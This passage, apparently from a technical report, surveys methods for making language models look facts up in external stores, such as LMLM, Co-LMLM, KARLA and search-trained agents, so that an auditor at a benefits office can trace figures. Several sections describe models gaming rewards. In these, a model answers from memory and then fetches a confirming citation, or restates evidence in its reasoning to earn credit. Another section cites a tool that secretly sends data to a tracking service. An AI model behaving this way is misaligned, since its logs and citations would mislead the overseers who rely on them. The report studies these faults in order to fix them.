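| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

The LMLM more than doubled the ordinary model's scores on biographies and obscure subjects. It came close to Llama 2 on FactScore and T-REx and scored far higher on PopQA, although Llama 2 has about 18 times as many weights. Counting only weights understates the LMLM's size, because its 54.6 million triples also take up space. Both of the smaller models trained only on Wikipedia, which suits these tests, so the most reliable comparison is between the two of them.

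The gain on T-REx depends partly on how strictly one scores the answers. Lookups made the right answer more likely to appear within five words, but hardly changed how often the first token was right. On that stricter measure, the 2025 version reports 34.6% for the LMLM and 34.5% for the ordinary model at this size.

It also explains how the researchers encouraged lookups during the tests. On FactScore, they added 5.0 to the model's raw score for the marker that opens a lookup, which multiplies the odds of that marker by $e^5$, or about 148. They added 2.0 to the scores of the other lookup markers. On T-REx, they forced a lookup at the missing word. These methods fairly test whether a model can use a store, but they don't show how often it would look something up unprompted.

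Lookups also lowered perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text, by an average of 1.98 when the models wrote their own requests. According to the 2025 version, the researchers had again fixed the places where lookups occurred. They conclude from these results that it is easier to learn to look facts up than to memorise them.

The researchers also tested how many facts to move out of the model and into the store. They first briefly trained one model with lookups and one without, then compared their losses on each fact. A large difference meant the ordinary model had struggled to learn the fact. Next they trained models with none, some or all of the facts in the store, moving the hardest ones first. Perplexity and FactScore kept improving as more facts were moved, and scores on tests of general language understanding did not fall. Zhao and colleagues limit this finding to facts that fit into triples,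 and an eligibility rule with three exceptions would fit poorly.

### The comparison with RAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the obvious alternative, since it requires no special pre-training. Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2, an older model with 355 million weights, four short passages from Wikipedia with each question. They compared it with an LMLM of the same size and design:

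| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-2 with RAG | 20.1 | 75.8 | 37.5 |
| LMLM | 23.9 | 58.7 | 52.0 |

RAG scored much higher than the LMLM on T-REx, whose statements come word for word from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia finds them almost perfectly. The LMLM did better on the other two tests.

But the two models had not trained on the same text. The 2025 version labelled the first row "Standard", its name for the ordinary models the researchers had trained themselves. The scores in that row were those of OpenAI's GPT-2, and the 2026 version corrects the label. The researchers' own ordinary model of this size had scored 44.9 on T-REx without retrieval, compared with GPT-2's 28.4, so RAG might have done better with that model. The table therefore cannot show how much of the LMLM's lead came from lookups and how much from its training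 text.

### Co-LMLM: a request without words

Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replace the written request with a vector. They argue that triples leave out too much knowledge, and that a short request discards most of the context that could help find the right entry. "Co" stands for "continuous", because the numbers in a vector can vary smoothly.

The store also changes. Each value is a piece of text of any form, copied from a source document, and the store keeps a link to that document. A lookup works like this:

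1. The model writes a marker that means a fact should come next.
2. Software takes the model's *hidden state* at that marker, which is the vector that the last layer has computed from all the text so far.
3. It searches the store for the most similar vector, which serves as the entry's key.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.7, it inserts the entry's text and a closing marker, and the model continues.

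If no entry is similar enough, the model continues without one. Feldman and colleagues intend this so that the model can still answer when the store lacks a fact. But the model may then give an outdated rate, as it may with the fallback in Crespin and colleagues' system.

This method also needs the facts to be marked. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked them in 60,000 documents and wrote a question for each fact. Two small models were then trained on these examples, one to find facts and the other to write questions. The first model only marks where a fact starts and ends, so every entry copies its source word for word. Zhao and colleagues' annotator had to write out the values itself, which leaves more room for error.

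Gemini was instructed to mark whatever someone might plausibly type into a search engine. "Paris is the capital of France" is one of the instructions' examples of a sentence to leave unmarked. A Co-LMLM is therefore meant to learn that fact in the ordinary way, and an auditor should not expect to find a lookup for it. A weekly benefit rate would easily pass the search-engine test.

To check the marking, Feldman and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 review the opening parts of 25 Wikipedia articles. The small models had missed only 19 of 723 facts. But the Wikipedia store has about 240 million entries, so at that rate they would miss millions of facts across the whole corpus, and the model would train on those facts in the ordinary way. This is only a rough estimate, because the sample is small and another language model did most of the checking.

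### Training the request and the answer together

Co-LMLM trains with two losses. One is the familiar loss for predicting the next token,

$$L_{\text{NTP}} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $M$ contains the tokens of each returned value and its closing marker. The opening marker still counts, since the model has to learn when to make a lookup.

The other loss teaches the model to produce useful vectors. Each fact gives two of them. The vector $f_i$ is the hidden state at the point where the document needs the fact. The vector $q_i$ is the hidden state after the same model has read the written question for that fact. In a batch of $B$ facts, training pulls each $f_i$ towards its own question and away from the others. If $s_{ik} = f_i \cdot q_k$ is the similarity between place $i$ in the documents and question $k$, the probability of matching the place with its own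 question is

$$P(q_i \mid f_i) = \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

A second probability, $P(f_i \mid q_i)$, starts from the question and picks out the right place. The *contrastive loss* averages the logarithms of the two and reverses the sign,

$$L_{\text{CL}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(\log P(q_i \mid f_i)+\log P(f_i \mid q_i)\big),$$

and the total is $L = L_{\text{NTP}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{CL}}$.

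All the vectors have length 1, so each $s_{ik}$ is a cosine similarity. The constant $\tau$ is 0.07, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the weights. If a fact has a similarity of 0.8 to its own question and 0.5 to one other, the right question gets $e^{0.3/0.07} \approx 73$ times the weight of the wrong one, and a probability of about 0.99. With 100 wrong questions at 0.5, the probability falls to about 0.42, so training would still push the fact's vector away from those of the wrong questions.

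After training, software runs the model over the documents once more and saves the hidden state at each marked fact as that entry's key. The written questions are no longer needed after this step, and the model does not write any when it makes a lookup.

### Results at 360 million weights

For a fair comparison, Feldman and colleagues also rebuilt the earlier LMLM with better marking and the same model design. The original method cut off each document after 1,024 tokens, which discarded about half of the text. The models in this table each have 360 million weights and were trained on Wikipedia. TriviaQA is a broad quiz, and SimpleQA has 1,000 deliberately difficult questions, each with one indisputable answer.

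| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Rebuilt LMLM | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |

On SimpleQA, the ordinary model got 3 questions right and Co-LMLM got 212. T-REx was the exception to Co-LMLM's lead, as it tied with the rebuilt LMLM there and lost by 40.5 to 42.9 among models with 135 million weights. Co-LMLM also averaged slightly lower on general language understanding, at 40.6 compared with 41.8 for the ordinary model.

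A Co-LMLM that also trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages scored 21.7 on SimpleQA. Feldman and colleagues point out that this is similar to GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, both far larger commercial models, though no longer recent. The comparison is less remarkable than it sounds, because SimpleQA's designers meant it to measure what models know from their weights, and Co-LMLM could consult a store of 240 million entries. The slight loss in language understanding disappeared in this web-trained model, which averaged 55.1, compared with 55.0 for its ordinary counterpart.

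This paper also has the comparison with RAG that the earlier one lacked, between models that trained on the same web text:

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

RAG still did better on the broad quiz and on sentences from Wikipedia, while Co-LMLM did better on obscure and difficult facts. Using both gave the best score on every test, but it also makes the model's answers harder to audit, because a fact could come from a retrieved passage, a lookup or the weights.

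### Written requests did worse

Feldman and colleagues tested directly whether the vectors help. They trained another model on the same marked text, but had it write a question in plain English before each fact. A separate, ready-made model then turned the question into a vector for the search.

| Request | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore | Time to form a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
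| Written question | 15.4 | 43.2 | 7.5 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 28.6 ms |
| Vector | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 | 2.2 ms |

Written questions were slower because the model had to produce about 13 tokens for each one. They were also less accurate on every test, and by a wide margin on SimpleQA.

Some of that gap may come from a difference in search models rather than from the use of words. Co-LMLM's vectors and its store come from the same model, which was trained specifically to match them, while the written questions relied on a general-purpose search model. Co-LMLM also learned to turn written questions into vectors, so it could write a question for the log and then search with its own vector for that question. Testing this would show more clearly how much accuracy is lost by making requests readable, but the paper does not report such a test.

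### Wrong lookups and missing lookups

To see why Co-LMLM still made mistakes, Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA questions. The model got 45 of them wrong. In 32 cases it made a lookup at the right point but received a wrong entry. In 12 it never made the lookup it needed. In the remaining case it received the right answer but failed to use it.

Some of the wrong entries were understandable. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward instead of the expected answer, Jonathan Kellerman, but at least five books have that title. When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, it retrieved a cinematographer named Philip Tannura and then facts about a photographic magazine. In one of the missing lookups, the model was asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle* and looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter.

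These results are fairly good news for the benefits office. Its table is small, and checking the entries should make the most common kind of mistake rarer. However, the evidence is limited to 45 mistakes on one test. A model that relies on the store this readily will also repeat any mistakes the clerks make.

To address the missing lookups, the researchers tried forcing one at the end of every question. The largest gain was 9.3 points, for the model with 135 million weights on T-REx. The model with 360 million weights gained at most 6.4 points, on TriviaQA. On the full PopQA test, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers but spoiled 63 that had been right. An office could force a lookup for every question about a rate, where a failed search is better than a remembered figure, and let the model decide for other questions.

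### What an auditor can read

An auditor can no longer read the request when it is a vector instead of words. If the assistant had requested "weekly rate" for the wrong allowance, a log of written requests would show the mistake. A log of Co-LMLM's lookups would show the request only as a long list of numbers, along with the returned text and the source document. In the case of *The Photo*, the auditor could see that the model had received a cinematographer's name, but not whether the request was for the film's director or for someone connected with photography. The difference matters because the two faults need different repairs.

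Training links each vector to a written question, so an auditor could look for the question closest to a logged vector and get a plausible, though not certain, reading of the request. A hidden state depends on everything in the context, and neither loss restricts it to what the question expresses. At the benefits office, a logged vector might also contain traces of a claimant's private message, and nobody could see them.

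Vector queries also make lookups harder to gate. When a query names an entity and a relation in text, the gate can check them against the permitted list before the search runs. A vector contains no names to check, so the gate would have to limit which entries a search may return. That could still restrict the assistant to the official rate table, but it could not block a request for a particular person's records while allowing other requests to the same source.

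Co-LMLM does better on the returned value, which comes with its source. The source is often needed, because some entries are as short as "monthly" and mean nothing alone. The triples name the entity and the relation, so they are easier to read by themselves, but they do not show which article a value came from unless someone has recorded it separately.

Vectors also tie the store to one model. The keys are that model's hidden states, which change with further training, so the old keys may no longer work well. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. Rebuilding the keys takes another run over all the documents, which is a small job for a rate table but a large one for the 2.2 billion entries in their biggest store. Written triples do not have this problem, so the office could keep the same table when it changed models.

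### Memory inside the network

Some designs let a model do lookups without an outside store. *Memory layers* add a large table of learned numbers to the network, and the model uses only a small part of it at a time. In 2026, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek described a related design called *conditional memory*. Feldman and colleagues group these methods as ways of giving a model more capacity and better recall, and note that people can't inspect or edit such memories directly.

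The word "lookup" can therefore be misleading in a product description. Software could keep a complete record of which rows of an internal table a model used, but each row would contain only numbers. The record would not help an auditor learn whether the rate was 92.40 or 96.10, or which document it came from.

| Design | Request | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| LMLM | readable entity and relation | readable value |
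| Co-LMLM | vector | readable text with its source |
| Memory inside the network | numbers | numbers |

Other methods fall between these. *Memorization sinks*, which Zhao and colleagues discuss, confine memorised material to particular neurons so developers can remove it more easily. The facts are then in a known place, but they are still in the weights and unreadable.

### How small these models are

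The largest model that either group pre-trained with lookups had 382 million weights, less than half of the billion that Karpathy guessed a good "cognitive core" might need. It was about a twentieth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B, which is itself small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues trained each of their models with at most eight days of computing on one H100 GPU. Even the Co-LMLM experiments used only 90 billion tokens of web text, compared with the 4 trillion used to train the published SmolLM2 model of the same size and design.

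Larger models might benefit less, because they can memorise more of the facts that a small model has to look up. But they might also make better use of what they retrieve. Zhao and colleagues say they used only small models because their computing power was limited, and they expect larger ones to improve, but the trend across two or three small sizes is weak evidence for that.

These models continue a text. Neither group trained its models to work as assistants that follow instructions or discuss a claimant's circumstances, and Feldman and colleagues leave that to later work. The further training could change when a model makes lookups and, in Co-LMLM, would disturb the keys to its store. An office that wanted an assistant built this way would also have to pay for the marking, the pre-training and the store before the assistant could answer a question about a rate.

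## Teaching an already trained model to use its sources

If the benefits office trains an existing assistant to consult the rate table, last year's rate of 92.40 will probably stay in the weights. An auditor then needs to know how often the model looks up a rate when it could answer without the table.

### Toolformer, WebGPT and GopherCite

Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, started from ordinary text and had a model find the places where a call would help:

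1. After seeing a few examples, the model proposed calls at many points in the text, such as a question to a search tool.
2. Software ran each call.
3. The researchers compared the model's loss on the following words with and without the result.
4. They kept a call only if its result lowered that loss by at least a set amount $\tau$. They then *fine-tuned* the model, meaning that they trained it further, on the text with those calls included.

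The filter in the fourth step is

$$L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \ge \tau.$$

Suppose that $\tau$ is 1 and the next word is the allowance's rate, 92.40. If the model gives 92.40 a probability of 0.01, its loss at that word is 4.6, and a successful lookup easily passes the filter. If the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.1, so no result can lower it by 1. The filter then discards the lookup, and the model learns to state the figure from memory.

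OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) learned from human judgements of their answers. WebGPT searched the web through a text-only browser, collected quotations and wrote an answer with references. People compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. GopherCite gave a word-for-word quotation with each answer, and people judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. It could decline a question when its answer's predicted score was low, which raised the average quality of the answers it did give.

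Human judges can tell whether a quotation supports an answer, but not whether the model got the answer from it. A model could produce the answer from its weights, then search for a matching quotation, and score just as well.

### Search-R1 and rewards for the final answer

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more probable. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to search. The prompt allows the model to search if it lacks some knowledge and to answer directly if it needs nothing more. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Training skips the retrieved passages when it adjusts the weights, much as Zhao and colleagues masked returned values. Compared with several forms of RAG, the method improved average scores by 41% for a model with 7 billion weights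 and 20% for one with 3 billion. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also used reinforcement learning to teach models to call a search engine.

One version of Search-R1 compares attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive, including any search requests, and less probable if it is negative.

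Suppose the office trained its assistant this way last year, when 92.40 was correct. In eight attempts at the question, the model looks up the rate four times and answers from memory four times. If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the average, so training favours neither behaviour. If one lookup returns the wrong allowance and leads to a wrong answer, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others get about 0.38. The average advantage of the four attempts with lookups is then about −0.38, so training pushes the model towards answering from memory.

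This reward favours lookups only when they make the answer right more often, so it doesn't favour looking up a fact that the model already remembers reliably. When the rate later changes to 96.10, the model still answers from memory and is wrong.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, also object that a correct answer earns the same credit whether the model used the evidence, never searched, or searched and then answered from memory. Their starting model, with 3 billion weights, could answer only 14% of one set of questions without searching, so it had good reason to search for most of the rest. A larger model would know more and have less reason to search, which would make the problem worse.

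Some later rewards don't solve this. *SIGHT* (2026) adds partial credit for finding the right evidence, but only when the final answer is wrong. IKEA, a method listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), gives a correct answer a higher reward the fewer searches it took, so a correct answer from memory gets the highest reward.

### How often models skip a search or make a needless one

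Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined models rewarded only for their final answers. At a size of 3 billion weights, 23.36% of attempts had at least one of three faults: no search at all, the same query twice, or a malformed or empty query. Because this figure combines the faults, it is only an upper limit on how often the model skipped searching. Attempts with a fault were correct 19.78% of the time, compared with 52.04% for the others. Hard questions may explain part of that gap, since a model that finds nothing is likely to repeat its query.

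In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer each of their own search requests without searching, using only their memory and the text so far. R1-Searcher could do so for 20.2% of its searches and Search-R1 for 27.7%. Some of those answers may have come from passages retrieved earlier rather than from the weights.

Wu and colleagues also checked the steps in which the models did not search. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of them and Search-R1 in 33.98%. They call this the "under-search" rate, but it counts errors rather than skipped searches, and some of the errors may be slips in reasoning that no search would have fixed. An auditor would also want to know about the correct steps, because a remembered fact leaves no entry in the log even when it is right.

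An auditor also needs some lookups that accuracy doesn't require. If the assistant can already recite this year's rate, it can answer correctly without looking it up, but then nobody can trace the figure to the table.

These measurements come from models with 3 to 7 billion weights. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) tested larger systems and found that the most accurate, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. *SciExplore* (2026) found the opposite on scientific tasks, where systems that searched more did better and GPT-5.1-search, which made fewer than two searches per question, did poorly. Task difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement. In *AutoSearch* (2026), one search was nearly enough for simple questions. Questions that combined several facts needed up to three,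 and further searches lowered accuracy.

A better search tool also reduces the number of searches. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a search tool that reads the model's written reasoning along with its query. On a test of very hard questions, it cut one system's searches from 31 to 26 per question and raised the system's accuracy from 49% to 66%. The benefits office should need far fewer searches, since one lookup in a well-organised table should answer a question about a rate.

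### Rewarding the search and the evidence

The most direct way to encourage lookups is to reward them. Wang and colleagues split training into two stages. In the first, the model gets a reward of 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, regardless of its final answer. A model that already knows the answer still has to retrieve it to get this reward. The second stage rewards correct final answers instead. For the model with 3 billion weights, the two stages reduced faulty attempts from 23.36% to 6.96% and raised correct answers from 36.0% to 40.3%.

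After about 50 training steps in the first stage, retrieval kept improving but the model's answers abruptly got worse. Adding a penalty of 0.2 for faults such as duplicate queries lowered the average score on the seven tests from 0.363 to 0.347. Because the second stage rewards only correct answers, it could gradually undo the model's habit of looking up facts it already knows.

Other methods reward supported claims. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, break a question into single facts and give credit when the model backs each one with a correct citation and connects them to its answer. *EG-GRPO* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and credits each piece of evidence only the first time the model being trained finds it, so repeating a search earns nothing. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains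 a separate model to judge how well the retrieved documents support an answer and whether those documents are independent of each other.

These rewards make answers easier to check but require extra judging during training. If they also penalise unsupported claims, the answers cover less, because the model loses credit for true statements that its sources omit. They also share GopherCite's weakness, since the model can earn full credit by answering from memory and finding a citation afterwards.

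Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, target exactly that behaviour, in which a model guesses from memory and then searches for confirmation. After each search, they take the model's next piece of reasoning and its next query, $m$ tokens in all. They calculate how probable these tokens are when the model can see the retrieved text and when software hides it:

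$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\big[\log p(\text{next step}\mid \text{text visible}) - \log p(\text{next step}\mid \text{text hidden})\big].$$

A score near zero means the model would probably have written the same thing without the evidence. Training standardises the scores within a group of attempts, so steps that depend less than average on the evidence count against the model. The score does not cover the final answer, which is rewarded only for being correct. A model might therefore raise its score by restating the passage in its reasoning and still answer from memory.

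Cheng and colleagues do test the answer. They delete the retrieved text just before the model answers and check whether the answer changes. A small predictor learns to estimate this from the model's internal state, which avoids repeating the test for every attempt. A second predictor estimates whether the model could have answered without searching. If $d$ is the first estimate and $b$ the second, the rewards for correct answers are

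$$r_{\text{one search}} = 1+\lambda\, d\,(1-b), \qquad r_{\text{no search}} = 1+\alpha\, b,$$

where $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the bonuses. Suppose that both are 0.5 and the model almost certainly knows the rate, with $b = 0.9$. Even if its answer depends entirely on the table, so that $d = 1$, a lookup earns 1.05 and a recited figure earns 1.45.

That makes sense for a company that wants fast answers, and Cheng and colleagues report fewer searches than other search methods in their main comparisons. The benefits office, however, would want to keep $d$ and drop $b$. Cheng and colleagues warn that rewarding dependence alone can encourage redundant searches, but the office might be happy to accept those. The deletion test can also fail if the model has already written "the table gives 96.10" in its reasoning, because deleting the table leaves the figure in the context and the answer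 may not change.

Another solution is to change the training questions. In *Dr. Free* (2026), a model that writes questions gets a higher reward when the evidence makes the answer much more probable than the question alone does. A question about a rate the model remembers would get almost no reward. The office could get a similar effect by using invented rates, which the model would have to look up to answer correctly. It might still answer from memory when asked about a real allowance.

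### KARLA: training from a store that already exists

An organisation with a good database can turn it into training text. Crespin and colleagues did this with two knowledge bases: YAGO, which covers general knowledge and has 109 million facts, and PrimeKG, which covers medicine. Their method has five steps:

1. Software picks an entity and up to seven facts about it, starting each time with the relation that has appeared least. It continues until every relation has at least 1,000 examples.
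2. GPT-5 mini writes a paragraph that includes the facts and marks each value. Software checks that no fact is missing and that the values match the store exactly.
3. A lookup takes the place of each marked value. It consists of a special token for the relation, the name of the entity, and the returned value with a short description.
4. In 10% of lookups, a failure marker replaces the value, so that the model learns to continue without one.
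5. The researchers fine-tune an existing model on the result and mask the returned values in the loss.

This produced 36,929 paragraphs from YAGO and 10,470 from PrimeKG. The models came from the Qwen3 family, had 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and were each trained on a single graphics processor. With 100 examples or fewer per relation, the models almost never wrote a correct request. With 1,000 examples per relation, the largest model got both the entity and the relation right in 87.9% of requests to YAGO and 94.8% of those to PrimeKG.

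The main tests used YAGO. One baseline was the original model, and another was the same model given a list of the relations and instructions for querying them. A third, a form of RAG, put all the store's facts about the entity into the context.

| Set-up | PopQA, 0.6B | PopQA, 8B | FactScore, 0.6B | FactScore, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.4 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Prompted to query the store | 15.4 | 35.7 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
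| Facts placed in the context | 54.5 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| KARLA | 78.6 | 80.6 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| KARLA with an empty store | 17.7 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 35.9 |

On obscure questions, the smallest KARLA model scored far above the largest original one. It also beat Zhao and colleagues' LMLM, which scored 52.0, though KARLA started from a stronger model and had a cleaner store. The PopQA test was also favourable because the researchers had replaced ambiguous names with exact Wikipedia titles. Crespin and colleagues write that KARLA outperforms the RAG baseline on biographies as well, but in their figures this holds only for the model with 4 billion weights. KARLA's biographies did contain more claims, about 40 each compared with about 30.

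With nothing in the store, the largest KARLA model answered 27.2% of PopQA questions correctly, almost the same share as the original model. This result, in the last row of the table, matters most to an auditor because it shows that the training left the old facts in the model.

KARLA has a clear advantage over an LMLM for auditing. An LMLM receives a value and must then copy it into its sentence, where it could write something else, whereas in KARLA software inserts the value directly into the sentence. If the assistant's reply contains an inserted 96.10, that figure came from the table, whatever the weights contain. The model can still request the wrong entry or put the right figure in a misleading sentence. When the researchers gave entities new facts in a test copy of the store, KARLA produced the new value 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the RAG baseline.

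When several values fit a request, the software picks one at random. This is harmless for a singer's awards, but at the benefits office it could return the wrong rate for an allowance that has separate rates for single people and couples. Each relation also has its own token, which prevents requests for relations that don't exist, but the office would have to train the model further to add a new type of entry. When the researchers let the models name relations in ordinary words instead, up to 10.9% of requests named one that the store didn't have.

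### Requiring a lookup, and declining without one

An office could simply tell its assistant to look up every fact. Crespin and colleagues tried this as a baseline, instructing models never to fill in facts from memory and always to query the store. When writing biographies, the models typically made one query and then continued from memory. They had not been trained to follow instructions, so a modern assistant would probably do better.

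Software can enforce the rule more strictly. With a system like KARLA, the software could hold back any sum of money it had not inserted itself. Every question about a rate would then need at least one lookup, so the claimant would wait slightly longer. The software would also hold back harmless figures, such as the claimant's own rent repeated back to them.

The table will sometimes have no entry, and then the assistant should decline to give a rate. Rewarding only correct answers teaches the opposite, since a guess may be right and declining never earns anything. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if

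$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With $k = 4$, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

This does not solve the office's problem, because a model can produce 92.40 with high confidence. The reward has to depend on the source. Trainers could remove an entry from a copy of the table, ask the model for the rate, and reward it only for declining to answer, even if the remembered figure would have been right. KARLA's fourth step already simulates failed lookups, but it trains the model to continue from memory. An office could rewrite those examples so that the assistant tells the claimant it has no current rate.

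Declining reduces coverage. When its store was empty, the largest KARLA model got 27.2% of its PopQA answers right. Declining every question would have lost those answers but avoided the 72.8% that were wrong, which is worthwhile for questions about benefit rates.

Access to search can make models worse at declining to answer questions they cannot answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered accuracy at declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. The harm was greatest for questions that left out necessary details, where models kept looking for evidence that could not settle the answer. For example, if a claimant asks for "my rate" without naming an allowance, the assistant should ask which one she means before it searches.

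Training examples can also discourage repeated searching. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples from a larger one. They kept an example with two searches only if the larger model failed when limited to one. Like Toolformer's filter, this tests whether a search improves the answer. An office that used this test should apply it only to second searches, so that every example keeps its first lookup.

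### What an auditor can conclude from each method

| Method | Facts left in the weights | If the log has a lookup | If it has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | all of them | the value was in the context | the model may have ignored the instruction |
| Fine-tuning, as in KARLA | nearly all | the inserted words came from the store | the model wrote the fact itself, probably from memory |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | nearly all | the model may only have been confirming a guess | the model probably answered from memory, as its training allowed |
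| Reinforcement learning for use of evidence | nearly all | the answer is more likely to depend on the source | the model probably answered from memory, unless the reward also covers known facts |
| Pre-training with lookups | common knowledge, and facts the marking missed | the value had less memory to compete with | the model guessed, or the fact was never marked |

Only pre-training does much to keep facts out of the weights, and so far researchers have tried this only on small models. For an office that needs a capable assistant now, KARLA-style fine-tuning is the best option for specific figures, as long as the assistant declines to answer when a lookup fails. The assistant would still fail a closed-book test because its weights would still contain facts. The auditor would therefore have to rely on software to insert the figure, and treat every other fact in the reply as possibly remembered.

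## Setting and enforcing the list of permitted sources

A figure that software copies into a reply is only as reliable as its source. If the benefits office's assistant could search the whole web, it might find an outdated rate of 92.40 in an old news article, and the log would accurately record that lookup. The office therefore has to decide in advance which sources the assistant may use and block all others.

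### Choosing the tools

The broadest decision is which tools to give the model. The office needs one that reads the rate table and perhaps another that opens its guidance pages. The assistant doesn't need tools that send email or run programs, and leaving them out is the easiest way to prevent their misuse.

A tool may do more than its description mentions. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that is described as only writing text to a file but also sends the text's length to a usage-tracking service. A lookup tool from an outside supplier could pass on claimants' questions in the same way. Adam and colleagues propose analysing a tool's code automatically to list its effects, such as writing files or contacting the network, so that software can refuse a call whose effects break the rules. They have tried this on one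 real set of tools. The office's own lookup tool may be short enough for an engineer to check by reading its code.

### Choosing the sources

Developers who use a commercial search tool can restrict it with a *domain filter*, a list of websites that the tool is either allowed to use or blocked from using. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a developer can list up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, and each entry also covers the site's subdomains. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a request can list allowed domains or blocked domains, but not both. An entry can include a path, such as `example.com/blog`, and administrators can restrict domains for their whole organisation.

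These filters are too coarse for a question about one rate. If the office allowed the government's whole domain, the search could return an archived page with last year's figure. Adding a path to the filter would limit the search to one part of the site, but not to one row of a table.

A list of blocked sites is much weaker than a list of allowed ones, because it leaves the rest of the web open. It may also fail to keep out the sites on it. One developer reported in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that blocked sites appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests, about 6%. This is a single unconfirmed report, and it doesn't concern lists of allowed sites. Anyone can run the same check, because OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted, not only the ones it cited.

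A filter also doesn't make the model search. In OpenAI's tool, searching is optional unless the developer requires it. Anthropic lets Claude decide when to search, and says that Claude looks up current rates but answers questions about established facts directly. Developers can set a maximum number of searches, but this doesn't ensure that any take place. If a model wrongly treated last year's rate as an established fact, it would answer without searching, and the filter would have no effect.

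### Choosing the argument values

A model can use the right tool on the right source and still request the wrong thing, such as another allowance or another person's record. The permitted list therefore has to cover the *arguments*, which are the values that the model fills in when it makes a call. If $T$ is the set of permitted tools and $A_{t,k}$ is the set of permitted values for argument $k$ of tool $t$, then the gate should run a call only if

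$$t \in T \quad\text{and}\quad a_k \in A_{t,k}\ \text{ for every argument } k.$$

When every argument has a fixed set of values, the number of permitted calls is the product of the sizes of those sets. Suppose the office has 60 allowances, two figures for each (the weekly rate and the earnings limit) and two kinds of household (single and couple). There are $60 \times 2 \times 2 = 240$ permitted calls, and the office can try them all before the assistant goes live. It could not do this for a search tool that takes free-text queries, or for Feldman and colleagues' vector requests.

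The model should not fill in any value that ordinary software already has. If the assistant could open a claimant's record, for example, the software should take the record number from her login, because the model might copy a different number from the conversation.

### Live sources and dated copies

A lookup can go to a live source, which may change, or to a copy saved on a known date. With a saved copy, an auditor can repeat last month's lookup and get the same result. The office can also check the copy before the assistant uses it, whereas a live web page may change after the check.

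A change in the source doesn't reach the office's copy until the copy is renewed. If the rates change once a year and the office renews its copy every 30 days, regardless of when the rates change, the copy is out of date for an average of 15 days after each change, or about 4% of the year. Weekly renewal reduces this to about 1%. With 30-day renewal, more than 4% of answers could be wrong, because claimants probably ask about rates most often just after they change. Giving every entry a start date and an end date is safer, because the gate can then refuse an expired entry even if nobody has renewed the copy.

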